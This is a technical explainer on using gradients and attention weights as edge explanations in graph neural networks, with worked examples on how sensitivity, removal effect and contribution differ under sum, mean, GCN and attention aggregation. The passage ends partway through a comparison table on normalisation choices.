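# Gradients and attention weights as edge explanations in graph neural networks: what they measure and how they compare with learned explainers

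## How a graph neural network uses edges, and what an edge score can mean

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, such as documents, atoms or people, and a set of edges that join some of them. A GNN can predict a property of a node (the topic of a document), a pair of nodes (whether two people will become friends) or the whole graph (whether a molecule causes mutations). The model passes numerical messages along the edges, so its prediction depends on which nodes are connected as well as on the data at each node. An edge attribution gives each edge a score meant to measure how much that edge mattered for one prediction.

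Two ways to get such scores with little computation are to differentiate the model's output with respect to the edges and, in models with an attention mechanism, to read off the attention weights. Both are best known as baselines. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) compared them with its own method, which finds scores by optimisation, and reported that its method beat both. However, *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He and Mishne, 2025) called gradient-based saliency maps a consistently strong baseline that often outperforms more sophisticated methods. Part of the difficulty is that "mattered" has several meanings, which can be told apart only by looking at the model's arithmetic.

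### One layer of message passing

Cora, a standard test dataset, is a citation network of 2,708 documents joined by 5,429 citation links. Each document is a node and each link is an edge. A node's features are a list of 1,433 numbers recording which words the document contains, and the task is to sort the documents into seven classes. In the adjacency matrix $A$, the entry $a_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, define their model for weighted matrices as well as binary ones. Because the entries can take values other than 0 and 1, it is possible to take a derivative with respect to an edge.

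A GNN has a few layers, often two or three. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) breaks each layer into three steps. The model computes a message for every edge from the current vectors of its two end nodes, aggregates the messages that arrive at each node, and updates each node's vector from the aggregate and the node's previous vector. The first layer starts from the node features, and the last layer's output vectors are the input to a classifier.

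Most of the common layers fit one template. Write $h_u$ for the vector of node $u$ before the layer and $h'_v$ for the vector of node $v$ after it:

$$h'_v=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)} c_{uv}\,W h_u\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, $W$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The coefficient $c_{uv}$ scales the message from $u$ to $v$, and the architectures differ mainly in how they set it.

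With sum aggregation, $c_{uv}=1$. The best-known example is the graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, which adds the node's own vector with a separate factor and replaces $W$ and $\sigma$ by a small ordinary neural network (MLP):

$$h'_v=\mathrm{MLP}\Big((1+\epsilon)\,h_v+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u\Big)$$

With mean aggregation, $c_{uv}=1/|N(v)|$, where $|N(v)|$ is the number of neighbours of $v$. Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, including repeats, while a mean preserves only the proportions. For example, if one node has neighbours with values 6, 3 and 3, and another has two copies of each, both means are 4 but the sums are 12 and 24.

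The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling lies somewhere between. It joins every node to itself with an extra edge, a self-loop, and then divides by the degrees at both ends:

$$c_{uv}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}$$

where $\tilde d_u$ is the number of edges at $u$, self-loop included. A message therefore shrinks if either its sender or its receiver has many connections.

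In these three designs the structure of the graph fixes the coefficients. The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, computes them from the node vectors instead. For each edge into $v$ the layer forms a raw score, and it then normalises the scores so that they are positive and sum to 1 over $v$'s neighbourhood, which again includes $v$ itself:

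$$e_{vu}=\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(\mathbf a^{\top}[Wh_v\,\|\,Wh_u]\big),\qquad c_{uv}=\alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k\in N(v)}\exp(e_{vk})}$$

The vector $\mathbf a$ is learned, $\|$ concatenates two vectors, and LeakyReLU is a ReLU that scales negative numbers down instead of setting them to zero. The result $\alpha_{vu}$ is the attention weight. A GAT layer usually runs several of these mechanisms, called heads, in parallel and concatenates or averages their outputs. Veličković and colleagues already suggested that analysing the learned weights "may lead to benefits in interpretability", citing earlier practice in machine translation.

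We can compare the four layers on a small graph. The node $v$ has the feature 0 and three neighbours with features 6, 3 and 3, which have no other connections. We set $W=1$ and leave out $\sigma$. The attention weights in the last row are made up.

| Layer | Factor on each neighbour's message | Result at $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 12 |
| Mean | 1/3 | 4 |
| GCN | $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 4}\approx 0.35$ | 4.24 |
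| GAT | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 (and 0.1 on $v$ itself) | 4.8 |

An edge acts independently of the others only in the first row. In the other three rows, removing one edge changes the factor on the remaining messages.

### The computation tree

After two layers, a node's vector depends on its neighbours' neighbours, and after three, it depends on nodes three steps away. A computation tree represents this dependence. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a tree rooted at the target node, in which each node's children are its neighbours and the node itself. The tree's depth equals the number of layers, and information flows from the leaves to the root.

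Take the path A – B – C, with the edges A–B and B–C, and a two-layer model with self-loops. The tree for target A is:

```
A
├── A
│   ├── A
│   └── B
└── B
    ├── A
    ├── B
    └── C
```

The tree for this three-node graph has five leaves. The edge B–C appears once in the tree, at the bottom right. The edge A–B appears three times: once in the second layer, where B's vector passes to A, and twice in the first layer, where B's features pass to A and A's features pass to B. Shin and colleagues found the same repetition in a trained two-layer GAT, where one directed edge next to the target appeared twice in the tree and an edge further out appeared once.

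The tree contains everything the model uses for this prediction, so an edge outside it cannot affect the output at A. Ying and colleagues built their method on this fact. An edge inside the tree may act in several places, and a method that returns a single number per edge has to combine its effects in those places.

### Three meanings of "this edge mattered"

One thing an edge score can measure is sensitivity: how fast the output changes as the edge's weight moves slightly away from its actual value. For an output $\Phi$ at target node $t$ and an edge of weight $w_{uv}$, He and Mishne define the edge gradient as

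$$\frac{\partial\,\Phi(t;G)}{\partial w_{uv}}\quad\text{at } w_{uv}=1,$$

since every edge of an unweighted graph has weight 1. Another is the removal effect, also called occlusion, which compares two complete runs of the model:

$$\Phi(t;G)-\Phi\big(t;\,G\setminus(u,v)\big)$$

The third is contribution, the share of the output that arrived through the edge when the output is split into parts that add up to it. It describes a single run of the network and involves no change to the graph, finite or infinitesimal.

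Outside the graph literature, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes local attribution, which describes the effect of tiny perturbations, from global attribution, which describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Its example is a linear forecast of capital from two investments, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$. The local attributions are the slopes, 1.05 and 10, which make the second investment look far more important. Global attribution multiplies each slope by the amount invested. If an investor puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the first contributes 1,050 and the second 100.

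For edges this particular source of disagreement disappears, because the "amount" is always 1. Others take its place, and the three-node path already contains one. Use sum aggregation with self-loops, set every feature and every $W$ to 1, leave out $\sigma$, and give the edge A–B the weight $w$. The first layer produces $1+w$ at A and $w+2$ at B. The second adds A's value to $w$ times B's:

$$\Phi(A)=(1+w)+w\,(w+2)=1+3w+w^2$$

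At $w=1$, the output and its derivative, $3+2w$, are both 5. Deleting the edge leaves an output of 1, so the removal effect is 4. The edge's contribution is 3 of the 5 units in the second layer and 2 of the 5 in the first. The derivative is larger than the removal effect because the route A → B → A crosses the edge twice. This route adds 2 to the derivative, one for each crossing, but deleting the edge removes only the 1 unit that the route adds to the output. For the edge B–C, which occurs once in the tree, the edge gradient, the removal effect and the first-layer contribution all equal 1.

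Normalisation produces a sharper conflict, in which an edge's contribution and its removal effect have opposite signs. In the earlier example of a node with neighbours 6, 3 and 3 under mean aggregation, the output is 4, and each edge carrying a 3 contributes 1 to it. Deleting one of those edges raises the mean to 4.5, so the removal effect is −0.5. Both scores are correct, because the edge supplied a quarter of the output but also lowered the mean.

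*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an edge. One can delete the edge and let the model recompute its degrees and attention weights, or keep the edge and set its message to zero. The removal effect defined above uses deletion. In the example just given, zeroing the message instead yields $(6+0+3)/3=3$ and an effect of +1, the same as the contribution. Di Mauro and colleagues proved that the two procedures always agree for GIN with sum aggregation and showed that they can differ for GCN, attention and mean aggregation. With untrained models on one small irregular graph, the largest difference in a raw class score was zero for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2, a later variant of GAT.

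In an early study, *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019), Baldassarre and Azizpour found a similar disagreement between explanations of a trained network. They trained a model on a toy epidemic, in which a sick node infects each neighbour unless that neighbour is immune or the link is "virtual", and asked why one healthy node became infected. Sensitivity analysis assigned high relevance to the infected node itself, because if it had been sicker at the start, it would have been sicker at the end. Layer-wise relevance propagation, a decomposition method, gave positive shares to the sick neighbour and the non-virtual link, and a negative share to the node's own initial health. Baldassarre and Azizpour found the second explanation closer to how a person would describe cause and effect, which is fair, though the first correctly describes the model's gradient.

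*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves a limit on scores for piecewise-linear models, which include ordinary ReLU networks. No method that gives one score per input can in general both depend only on the local linear piece, as a sensitivity does, and account completely for the output, as a contribution does. This is because a linear function of $D$ inputs has $D$ slopes and a constant, and $D$ scores cannot hold $D+1$ numbers. The theorem does not apply exactly as stated to an edge weight that the model reuses in every layer, since such a weight can enter as a square, as $w$ did above. Still, it gives little reason to expect that a better formula will make the three meanings coincide.

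### Faithfulness and human expectation

All three quantities describe the model, not what a chemist or a sociologist would expect it to use. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper is about language models, but its terms apply equally well to graphs.

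The distinction matters for graphs because several patterns may each be enough to determine the same label. If every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains both a ring and a nitro group, a model can classify perfectly using only one of them. A faithful explanation then highlights only that one, and a reader who expects both will mark it as incomplete. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) identifies common pitfalls in how researchers generate synthetic test data and in the metrics they then apply.

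There is also no direct way to measure faithfulness, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes the validation of faithfulness as an open problem, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models. For graphs, one such proxy is to delete edges and observe how the output changes. Almost by construction, this favours scores that track the effect of removing an edge.

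### The two baselines, GRAD and ATT

Ying and colleagues named the two scores that take little compute, and much of the later literature uses those names. GRAD is the gradient of the GNN's loss function with respect to the adjacency matrix (and, for feature explanations, with respect to the node features). Training minimises the loss, which measures how far the predicted class probabilities are from a given label, so GRAD is not quite the derivative of the output defined above. Baldassarre and Azizpour had pointed out that if the edges have no features of their own, a gradient with respect to features cannot show that a connection mattered. Treating the adjacency matrix as an input solves this problem.

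The GNNExplainer paper argues that gradients can mislead, for instance through saturation, and that discrete inputs such as adjacency matrices make this worse because the gradient may be very large over only a very small interval. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, a survey by Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), makes the related criticism that squared gradients reflect sensitivity and cannot accurately show importance. This assumes that importance is one of the other two meanings.

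ATT is an edge's attention weight averaged over all layers of a GAT. Ying and colleagues averaged because they saw no obvious way to choose among the layers, since cycles can make a node's direct neighbour also its neighbour at two steps. Self-loops have the same effect without a cycle, as in the tree above, where B is both one step and two steps from the root. Shin and colleagues call the layer-wise average naive and note that most studies of GNN explanation have not gone beyond it.

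Ying and colleagues object that attention gives an edge the same weight whichever node's prediction is being explained, although the edge may be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's. This follows from the GAT formula, in which $\alpha_{vu}$ depends only on the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours, not on which node is being explained. They computed the GRAD baseline on the same trained GNN that their own method explained, but the ATT baseline requires attention layers, so they trained a separate GAT on each dataset and used its attention weights. The ATT scores in their comparison therefore describe a different model from the one explained by GRAD and their method.

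## What the derivative with respect to an edge weight computes

The edge gradient treats an entry of the adjacency matrix as a continuous variable. Under sum aggregation, the entry multiplies the message sent along that edge, so an edge of weight 0.9 would deliver nine-tenths of the message.

*Explain Graph Neural Networks to Understand Weighted Graph Features in Node Classification* (2020) is an early paper that uses this derivative as an edge score. It differentiates the score of the correct class with respect to each edge weight, sets negative values to zero and divides the results by the largest one. Daza, Chu and colleagues (2024) keep the negative values in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Node Similarity on Graphs*. They interpret the size of the gradient as how much the edge's presence influences the prediction, and its sign as the direction of that influence. Whether this interpretation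 is fair depends on which terms the derivative sums.

### The message times the sensitivity

Suppose first that the edge from $u$ to $v$ has a separate weight $w_{uv}^{(\ell)}$ in each layer $\ell$, with all of these weights equal to 1. A sum-aggregating layer without bias terms (constants added at each node) computes

$$z_v^{(\ell)}=\sum_{u\in N(v)}w_{uv}^{(\ell)}\,W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)},\qquad h_v^{(\ell)}=\sigma\big(z_v^{(\ell)}\big).$$

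The weight $w_{uv}^{(\ell)}$ appears in only one place, the sum at $v$, where it multiplies the message $W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}$. Raising the weight by a small amount $\delta$ therefore adds $\delta$ times the message to $z_v^{(\ell)}$. The effect on the output depends on how sensitive the output is to $z_v^{(\ell)}$, so the chain rule gives an inner product:

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial w_{uv}^{(\ell)}}=\Big\langle \frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial z_v^{(\ell)}},\;W^{(\ell)}h_u^{(\ell-1)}\Big\rangle$$

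The layerwise edge gradient is the dot product of the message sent along the edge and the output's sensitivity at the receiver. The message depends on the sender's own features and whatever reached the sender in earlier layers. The sensitivity depends on the computation between the receiver and the target. For example, if the message is $(3,-1)$ and the sensitivity is $(0.5,2)$, the gradient is $1.5-2=-0.5$. An edge with a large message can have a gradient of zero if the output is insensitive to changes in the message's direction.

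An ordinary GNN uses the same adjacency matrix in every layer, so a single weight $w_{uv}$ stands in all $L$ places at once. Moving it moves all the copies together, and the effects add:

$$\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial w_{uv}}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial w_{uv}^{(\ell)}}$$

Neither formula requires the network to be linear, a point He and Mishne also make about their version of the layerwise expression. An undirected edge is two directed edges that share a weight, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients for the two directions.

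Gradients are attractive in practice because they are fast to compute. One forward pass computes all the messages and one backward pass computes all the sensitivities, which together give the gradient for every edge in the graph. The removal effect needs a new forward pass for each edge. *Edge-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks by Extending Explainability Methods* (Kasanishi, Wang and Yamasaki, 2021) reports that edge-by-edge removal took an average of 3.63 seconds on Cora and 704.6 seconds on a network of Amazon products.

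### A path with three nodes

In the path t – j – k, t is the target and the nodes have features 2, 5 and 3, respectively. The model has two linear layers with sum aggregation, no self-loops and every $W$ equal to 1, so the output is $\Phi(t)=(A^2x)_t$. In the first layer, j adds 2 from t and 3 from k to get 5. In the second layer, t receives this 5 from j, so the output is 5. The feature of j, which is also 5, does not affect the output because, without self-loops, no route of exactly two steps leads from j to t.

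| Edge | Gradient in layer 1 | Gradient in layer 2 | Edge gradient | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| j → t | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| t → j | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| k → j | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| j → k | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t – j, both directions | 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| j – k, both directions | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Every entry for a single direction is a message times a sensitivity. For example, the edge k → j carries a message of 3 in the first layer, and the output rises by 1 for each unit that arrives at j. In the second layer, the message along the same edge does not reach the target.

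The four directed gradients add up to 10, twice the output. Each one equals the effect of removing that direction alone. For the undirected edge t – j, the gradient is 7, but removing the edge changes the output by only 5. The two values differ because one route crosses the edge twice, as on the path A – B – C.

The matrix of derivatives also has entries for pairs of nodes with no edge between them. In this example, the absent edge k → t has a gradient of 5, because k has the value 5 after the first layer (received from j) and would pass it straight to the target. This gradient is the rate at which the output would change as the edge's weight increased from zero. It is useful for editing a graph, but an explanation of the existing edges should leave it out.

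Kasanishi and colleagues use "saliency" for a different quantity. They add up the derivatives of the output with respect to the transformed vectors at the edge's two ends, without multiplying by those vectors. Their formula gives t – j and j – k a score of 1 each in the first layer of our path, although one edge carries a 2 towards the target and the other a 3.

### Counting walks

A walk is a sequence of steps along edges that may revisit nodes and edges. Multiplying out a linear network turns its output into a sum over walks of length $L$ that end at the target. Here there are two: t → j → t, which delivers 2, and k → j → t, which delivers 3. If the edge t – j has weight $w$ and the edge j – k has weight $w'$, then

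$$\Phi(t)=2w^2+3ww'.$$

Differentiating brings each exponent down as a factor, so in general the gradient counts a walk once per crossing, while removing the edge eliminates the walk only once. Write $c_\pi$ for the amount that walk $\pi$ delivers and $n_\pi$ for the number of times it crosses the edge:

$$\text{edge gradient}=\sum_{\pi} n_\pi\,c_\pi,\qquad \text{removal effect}=\sum_{\pi:\,n_\pi\ge 1}c_\pi$$

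For t – j, the gradient is $2\cdot 2+1\cdot 3=7$ and the removal effect is $2+3=5$. In a linear network with sum aggregation, the two scores agree whenever no walk crosses the edge more than once. If every walk contributes a non-negative amount, the gradient lies between the removal effect and $L$ times the removal effect.

With mixed signs there is no such guarantee. If the feature of t is −2 instead of 2, the output is $-2+3=1$. Removing t – j reduces it to 0, so the removal effect is +1, but the gradient is $2\cdot(-2)+3=-1$. Both are correct, since the output rises to 1.125 when the weight drops to 0.75, then falls to 0 when the weight reaches 0. Daza and colleagues read the gradient's sign as the direction in which the edge's presence acts. That reading gives the wrong direction for this edge, even though the network has no nonlinearity.

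Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that, because the adjacency matrix is used repeatedly, layers combine multiplicatively and a first-order analysis of single edges cannot identify which edges act together. The gradient of 7 for t – j does not show that 3 of it depends on j – k also being present. Their simplest method, GNN-GI, scores whole walks by nesting one derivative inside another, and on our path it returns the 2 and the 3 directly. However, a full explanation needs one pass per walk, and the number of walks can grow exponentially with depth.

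Finding only the most relevant walk takes much less computation. He and Mishne's method searches the computation graph layer by layer. They tested it on a four-layer ReLU network that predicts how far a node is from the nearest infected one. For nodes with a single shortest infection path, the search recovered that path in 99.07% of cases, against 91.12% for an earlier method that averages over neurons. Both took about eight seconds. The products of derivatives along a walk thus contain usable information about a trained nonlinear model, at least on a task whose answer is itself a path.

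### Why the gradients sum to L times the output

Every walk in an $L$-layer network has $L$ steps, so crediting each step with the full amount its walk delivers counts each walk $L$ times. This is why the gradients in the example sum to 10 when the output is 5.

The same result follows from Euler's identity for homogeneous functions, and this route also covers networks with ReLU. A function is positively homogeneous of degree $L$ if multiplying its input by any positive number $s$ multiplies its value by $s^L$. Schnake and colleagues show that a GNN has this property in its graph matrix if its other components are piecewise linear and have no biases. Scaling the matrix by $s$ scales every sum in the first layer by $s$. This changes no signs, so the same ReLU units stay active. The second layer then receives inputs that are $s$ times as large and multiplies them by $s$ again, and so on, which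 gives $\Phi(sA)=s^L\,\Phi(A)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $s$ and setting $s=1$ gives

$$\sum_{u,v}a_{uv}\frac{\partial\Phi}{\partial a_{uv}}=L\,\Phi(A),$$

provided the derivative exists, meaning that no ReLU unit sits exactly at its kink. Absent edges drop out because their $a_{uv}$ is 0.

Self-loops count as edges in this sum. In the earlier example of the path A – B – C with self-loops and all features equal to 1, the output was 5 and the two ordinary edges had gradients of 5 and 1. The self-loops contribute the remaining 4, with 3 at A and 1 at B. The gradients of the ordinary edges alone therefore need not sum to $L$ times the output.

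Dividing these gradients by $L$ gives contributions in the sense defined earlier, which are parts that add up to the output. On the path t – j – k the parts are 3.5 and 1.5. This method splits the amount each walk adds to the output equally among the walk's steps. That is one defensible way to share credit, but nothing in the model favors it over other ways. For this class of networks, sensitivity and contribution differ only by a constant factor, while the removal effect is not a constant multiple of either.

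The identity fails when the model has biases. Suppose that every node in the path adds a constant 1 at the end of the first layer. The output becomes 6, but the directed gradients are 6, 2, 3 and 0, which sum to 11 instead of 12. The constant enters at j and crosses only one edge before reaching the target, so it is counted once instead of twice. A constant added at the end of the last layer would cross no edges and appear in no gradient. Schnake and colleagues warn that biases may leave a significant part of the prediction unattributed. The identity also changes when the model divides by node degrees, because these depend on the edge weights.

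### One layer at a time

The mismatch between 7 and 5 disappears if the edge has a separate weight in each layer. Each walk crosses each layer exactly once, so a linear network's output is a straight-line function of any one of these weights when the others stay fixed. The derivative with respect to that weight therefore equals the output when the weight is 1 minus the output when it is 0.

He and Mishne derive two results from this for linear GNNs with sum aggregation. First, the layerwise gradients in any single layer add up to the output. In the path example, the first layer gives $2+3=5$ and the second gives 5. Second, the layerwise gradient of an edge equals its layerwise removal effect, which is the change in the output from removing the edge from only that layer. Removing any set of edges from one layer likewise changes the output by exactly the sum of their gradients.

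The result applies to deleting an edge from one layer of the model. Removing a citation from a dataset deletes it from all layers at once, and the result carries over to that case only where no walk uses the edge twice. For example, deleting t – j from the second layer alone lowers the output by 5, and deleting it from the first alone lowers it by 2. Deleting it from both lowers the output by 5, not 7, because the second-layer deletion already removes everything that the first-layer deletion would remove.

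Trained networks have ReLU units, and removing an edge can switch some of them on or off. To extend their result to such networks, He and Mishne assume that every unit is active with the same probability $\rho$, independently of the others. Each ReLU layer then multiplies a walk's contribution to the output by $\rho$ on average. All walks pass through the same number of ReLU layers, so the expected output is a constant multiple of the output of the network without its ReLUs.

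Under this assumption, the layerwise contributions, averaged over random activation patterns, have the same ratios as in the linear network, so their ranking is unchanged. This does not imply that the gradient matches the removal effect for a particular trained model and input. In that case, a unit's activity is not random, because it depends on the features and on the edges whose importance is being measured.

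In experiments, gradients match the effects of removing edges better than the assumption would suggest. On the infection task, He and Mishne found very high cosine similarity between layerwise gradients and layerwise removal effects in all four layers of the ReLU network. They ran the same comparison on GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers, using eight real datasets, and regard the results as confirmation. However, cosine similarity depends mostly on the edges with the largest scores, so it can be high even when the scores of weaker edges are inaccurate.

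### What the gradient inherits from the shape of the graph

If the gradient is a sum over walks, it must depend on how many walks there are. That number depends only on the graph and the number of layers, so one could calculate it before training the model.

Loveland and Caceres (2023), in *Network Design through Graph Neural Networks*, study this dependence because they want to use gradients to decide which edges of a network to delete. They analyse a two-layer linear GNN with self-loops, $(A+I)^2XW$, in which a mask value $M_{uv}$ multiplies the message on each edge. For a target $i$, a neighbour $j$, and a node $k$ that is a neighbour of $j$ but not of $i$, the derivatives of the target's final vector $r_i$ (before multiplication by $W$) at mask values of 1 are

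$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial M_{ij}}=2x_j+2x_i+\sum_{k\in N(j),\,k\neq i}x_k,\qquad \frac{\partial r_i}{\partial M_{jk}}=x_k.$$

The first formula includes every walk that crosses the edge next to the target. The features of $j$ can move to $i$ in the first step and stay there, or stay at $j$ for the first step and then move to $i$. The features of $i$ move to $j$ and back, which counts twice because this walk crosses the edge twice. The features of each of $j$'s other neighbours pass through $j$ to $i$ once. Only one walk crosses the edge further out.

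With all features equal to 1, the near edge scores $d_j+3$, where $d_j$ is the number of neighbours of $j$, and the far edge scores 1. On the path A – B – C, these scores are 5 and 1, as before. If $j$ is a hub with 50 neighbours, the near edge scores 53.

Class labels affect the derivative in a similar way. Loveland and Caceres let each node's features indicate its class, plus some noise. If there is no noise, $W$ is the identity and the score is for the target's own class, the derivative for an edge to a neighbour in that class is 4, plus 1 for each of the neighbour's other neighbours in the class. It is 13 if the neighbour has ten others, nine of them in the class, and 6 if it has two others, both in the class. The first edge has the larger derivative although a smaller proportion of its neighbour's connections are within the class. Loveland and Caceres describe the corresponding terms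 as scaling with degree and with homophily, the tendency of connected nodes to share a class. They assume masks that start at random values between −1 and 1, where positive and negative terms partly cancel. At the actual weight of 1, the terms do not cancel in this way.

They call these effects biases and point out that gradients can lead to wrong edits when distance or degree is irrelevant to the task, such as deleting noisy edges spread evenly over a graph. I think the wrong edits have a different cause.

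The removal effect of the near edge in the same network is $d_j+2$, only 1 less than its gradient, because cutting the link to a hub also cuts off everything behind it. The gradient therefore measures the model's dependence on that edge almost exactly. It can still be wrong to infer from this dependence that the edge matters for the task.

Sometimes that step is sound. Schnake and colleagues trained a GIN to distinguish graphs that grow around hubs (high-degree nodes) from graphs with more evenly spread connections. All node features were 1, so the model could only use the graph structure to tell the classes apart. Using their walk-based method, they found that walks passing through or staying at the hub contributed most to a prediction of the hub class, which is consistent with hubs being what distinguishes that class.

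Loveland and Caceres also looked at masks trained by gradient descent on two synthetic tasks, in which a small grid or cycle is attached to a binary tree. With a GCN, edges closer to the target received higher scores. With GCNII, a variant designed to keep node vectors distinct in deep networks, this relation was weaker. Both models were given the same tasks, so some of the distance effect must come from the architecture.

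Their remedy is to delete the highest-scoring edges, recompute the gradients and repeat, which improved on earlier editing methods by up to 50%. Recomputing helps because deleting one edge can change the gradients of others. On the path t – j – k, for example, deleting j – k lowers the gradient of t – j from 7 to 4.

Averaging changes the role of hubs. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) measure the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ by differentiating the final vector of $x$ with respect to the input features of $y$ and summing the absolute values. They consider a GCN that averages over each node and its neighbours, and make the same kind of random-ReLU assumption as He and Mishne. In expectation, the influence on $x$ is distributed like the final position of a random walker who starts at $x$ and takes one step per layer, choosing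 uniformly among the current node and its neighbours. The proof weights each walk by the product of the factors $1/\tilde d$ along it, which is the probability that the walker takes that route. The trained weight matrices contribute a factor that is the same for every node and cancels when the influences are normalised.

The theorem is about node features, but it extends to edges through the message-times-sensitivity formula. If the averaging factors are held fixed and all features and weights are set to 1, the edge gradient in the linear network is the expected number of times the walker crosses the edge. On the path t – j – k with self-loops and two layers, this is 11/12 (about 0.92) for t – j and 1/6 for j – k, so the nearer edge still scores much higher. If j is instead a hub with 50 neighbours, the score of t – j falls to 0.76 and the score of each edge beyond the hub falls to 1/102.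 With sum aggregation, the same hub raised the score of the near edge to 53 and left each far edge at 1.

Edge gradients also depend on the graph structure around the target. Xu and colleagues note that a random walk starting in the dense core of a social network can reach almost any part of the core within a few steps, while one starting in a sparse, tree-like region stays local for longer. Gradients for a target in the core will therefore tend to be small and spread over many edges, so a fixed cut-off such as "the top ten edges" captures less of their total. In their heat maps for trained GCNs, the measured influence resembled the random-walk prediction. That prediction does not use the trained weights, so an untrained network should show a similar pattern. A high score for an edge next to the target is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about that edge in particular.

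Some methods use the structural pattern without computing a gradient. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) starts from the same linear approximation, in which influence depends on the number and strength of the paths between two nodes. Its method looks for edges that might spread bias among nodes with the same sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, and prioritizes those at hubs or in triangles.

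How closely explanation scores track node degree varies with the method. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared several methods on biological networks, scoring nodes instead of edges. Scores from integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the real one, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with node degree. The logarithm of the degree explained 19.6% of their variance, compared with 8.5% for GNNExplainer and less than 0.1% for layer-wise relevance propagation. Many disease genes were expected to have high degree anyway, so the correlation alone cannot separate biological signal from the effect of counting walks.

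## Normalisation, sign and output: choices that change the gradient

In a sum-aggregating layer, an edge weight only multiplies one message. A GCN or a mean-aggregating layer also divides by a node's degree, which is a sum of edge weights, so raising one weight strengthens one message and weakens the others at the same node. Authors and software libraries differ in how they handle this normalisation effect, which output they differentiate, and whether they keep the sign. Several quantities are therefore called the edge gradient, and they can rank the same edges differently.

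### Averaging over neighbours

Suppose node $v$ has $d$ neighbours and receives the message $m_u$ from neighbour $u$. A layer that takes a weighted mean, with no nonlinear function, computes

$$h'_v=\frac{\sum_k w_{kv}\,m_k}{\sum_k w_{kv}}.$$

The weight $w_{uv}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator. By the quotient rule, the derivative is $m_u$ divided by the total weight, minus the weighted sum of messages divided by the total weight squared. With every weight equal to 1, the total is $d$ and the expression simplifies to

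$$\frac{\partial h'_v}{\partial w_{uv}}=\frac{m_u-\bar m_v}{d},$$

where $\bar m_v$ is the mean of the incoming messages. An edge has a positive gradient if its message is above the neighbourhood average, even if the message itself is negative. In a deeper network, the layerwise edge gradient is again an inner product with the output's sensitivity at the receiver, but $(m_u-\bar m_v)/d$ replaces the message.

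Suppose four neighbours send 3, 1, 1 and −1. Their mean is 1, and the edge gradients are 0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Deleting the edge that carries 3 lowers the mean to 1/3, so its removal effect, the drop in the mean, is 0.67. Deleting an edge that carries 1 has no effect, and deleting the one that carries −1 has an effect of −0.67. In general, the removal effect is $(m_u-\bar m_v)/(d-1)$, which is the gradient times $d/(d-1)$. For a single averaging layer, the gradient and deletion therefore rank the edges at a node in the same order.

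The contributions are instead 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, which add up to the output of 1. The gradients at every node add up to 0, because multiplying all the weights at a node by the same factor leaves the mean unchanged. Under sum aggregation without biases, the gradients added up to $L$ times the output.

If all the messages at a node are identical, every gradient is zero. For example, four neighbours that each send 5 produce a mean of 5, and removing any one of them leaves the mean unchanged. In a citation network where most neighbours share the target's topic, this gradient singles out the neighbours that differ. It is also zero when a node has only one neighbour, although deleting that edge removes the node's entire input.

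In the random-walk example from the previous section, the edge scores depend on whether the denominator changes with the edge weights. With the averaging factors held fixed and all features equal to 1, the edges of the path t – j – k scored 11/12 and 1/6. If the factors change with the weights, both scores are 0, because an average of ones is 1 whatever the weights are.

### Three places to differentiate

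The gradient just derived treats the raw adjacency matrix as the input and recomputes the degrees. Another option is to differentiate with respect to one entry of the normalised matrix, whose entries here are all 1/4, while the others stay fixed. The derivative is then the message itself. A third option is to multiply each normalised message by a mask value of 1 and differentiate with respect to the mask, which gives the message divided by 4.

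| Message | Raw adjacency matrix | Normalised matrix | Mask on finished messages | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
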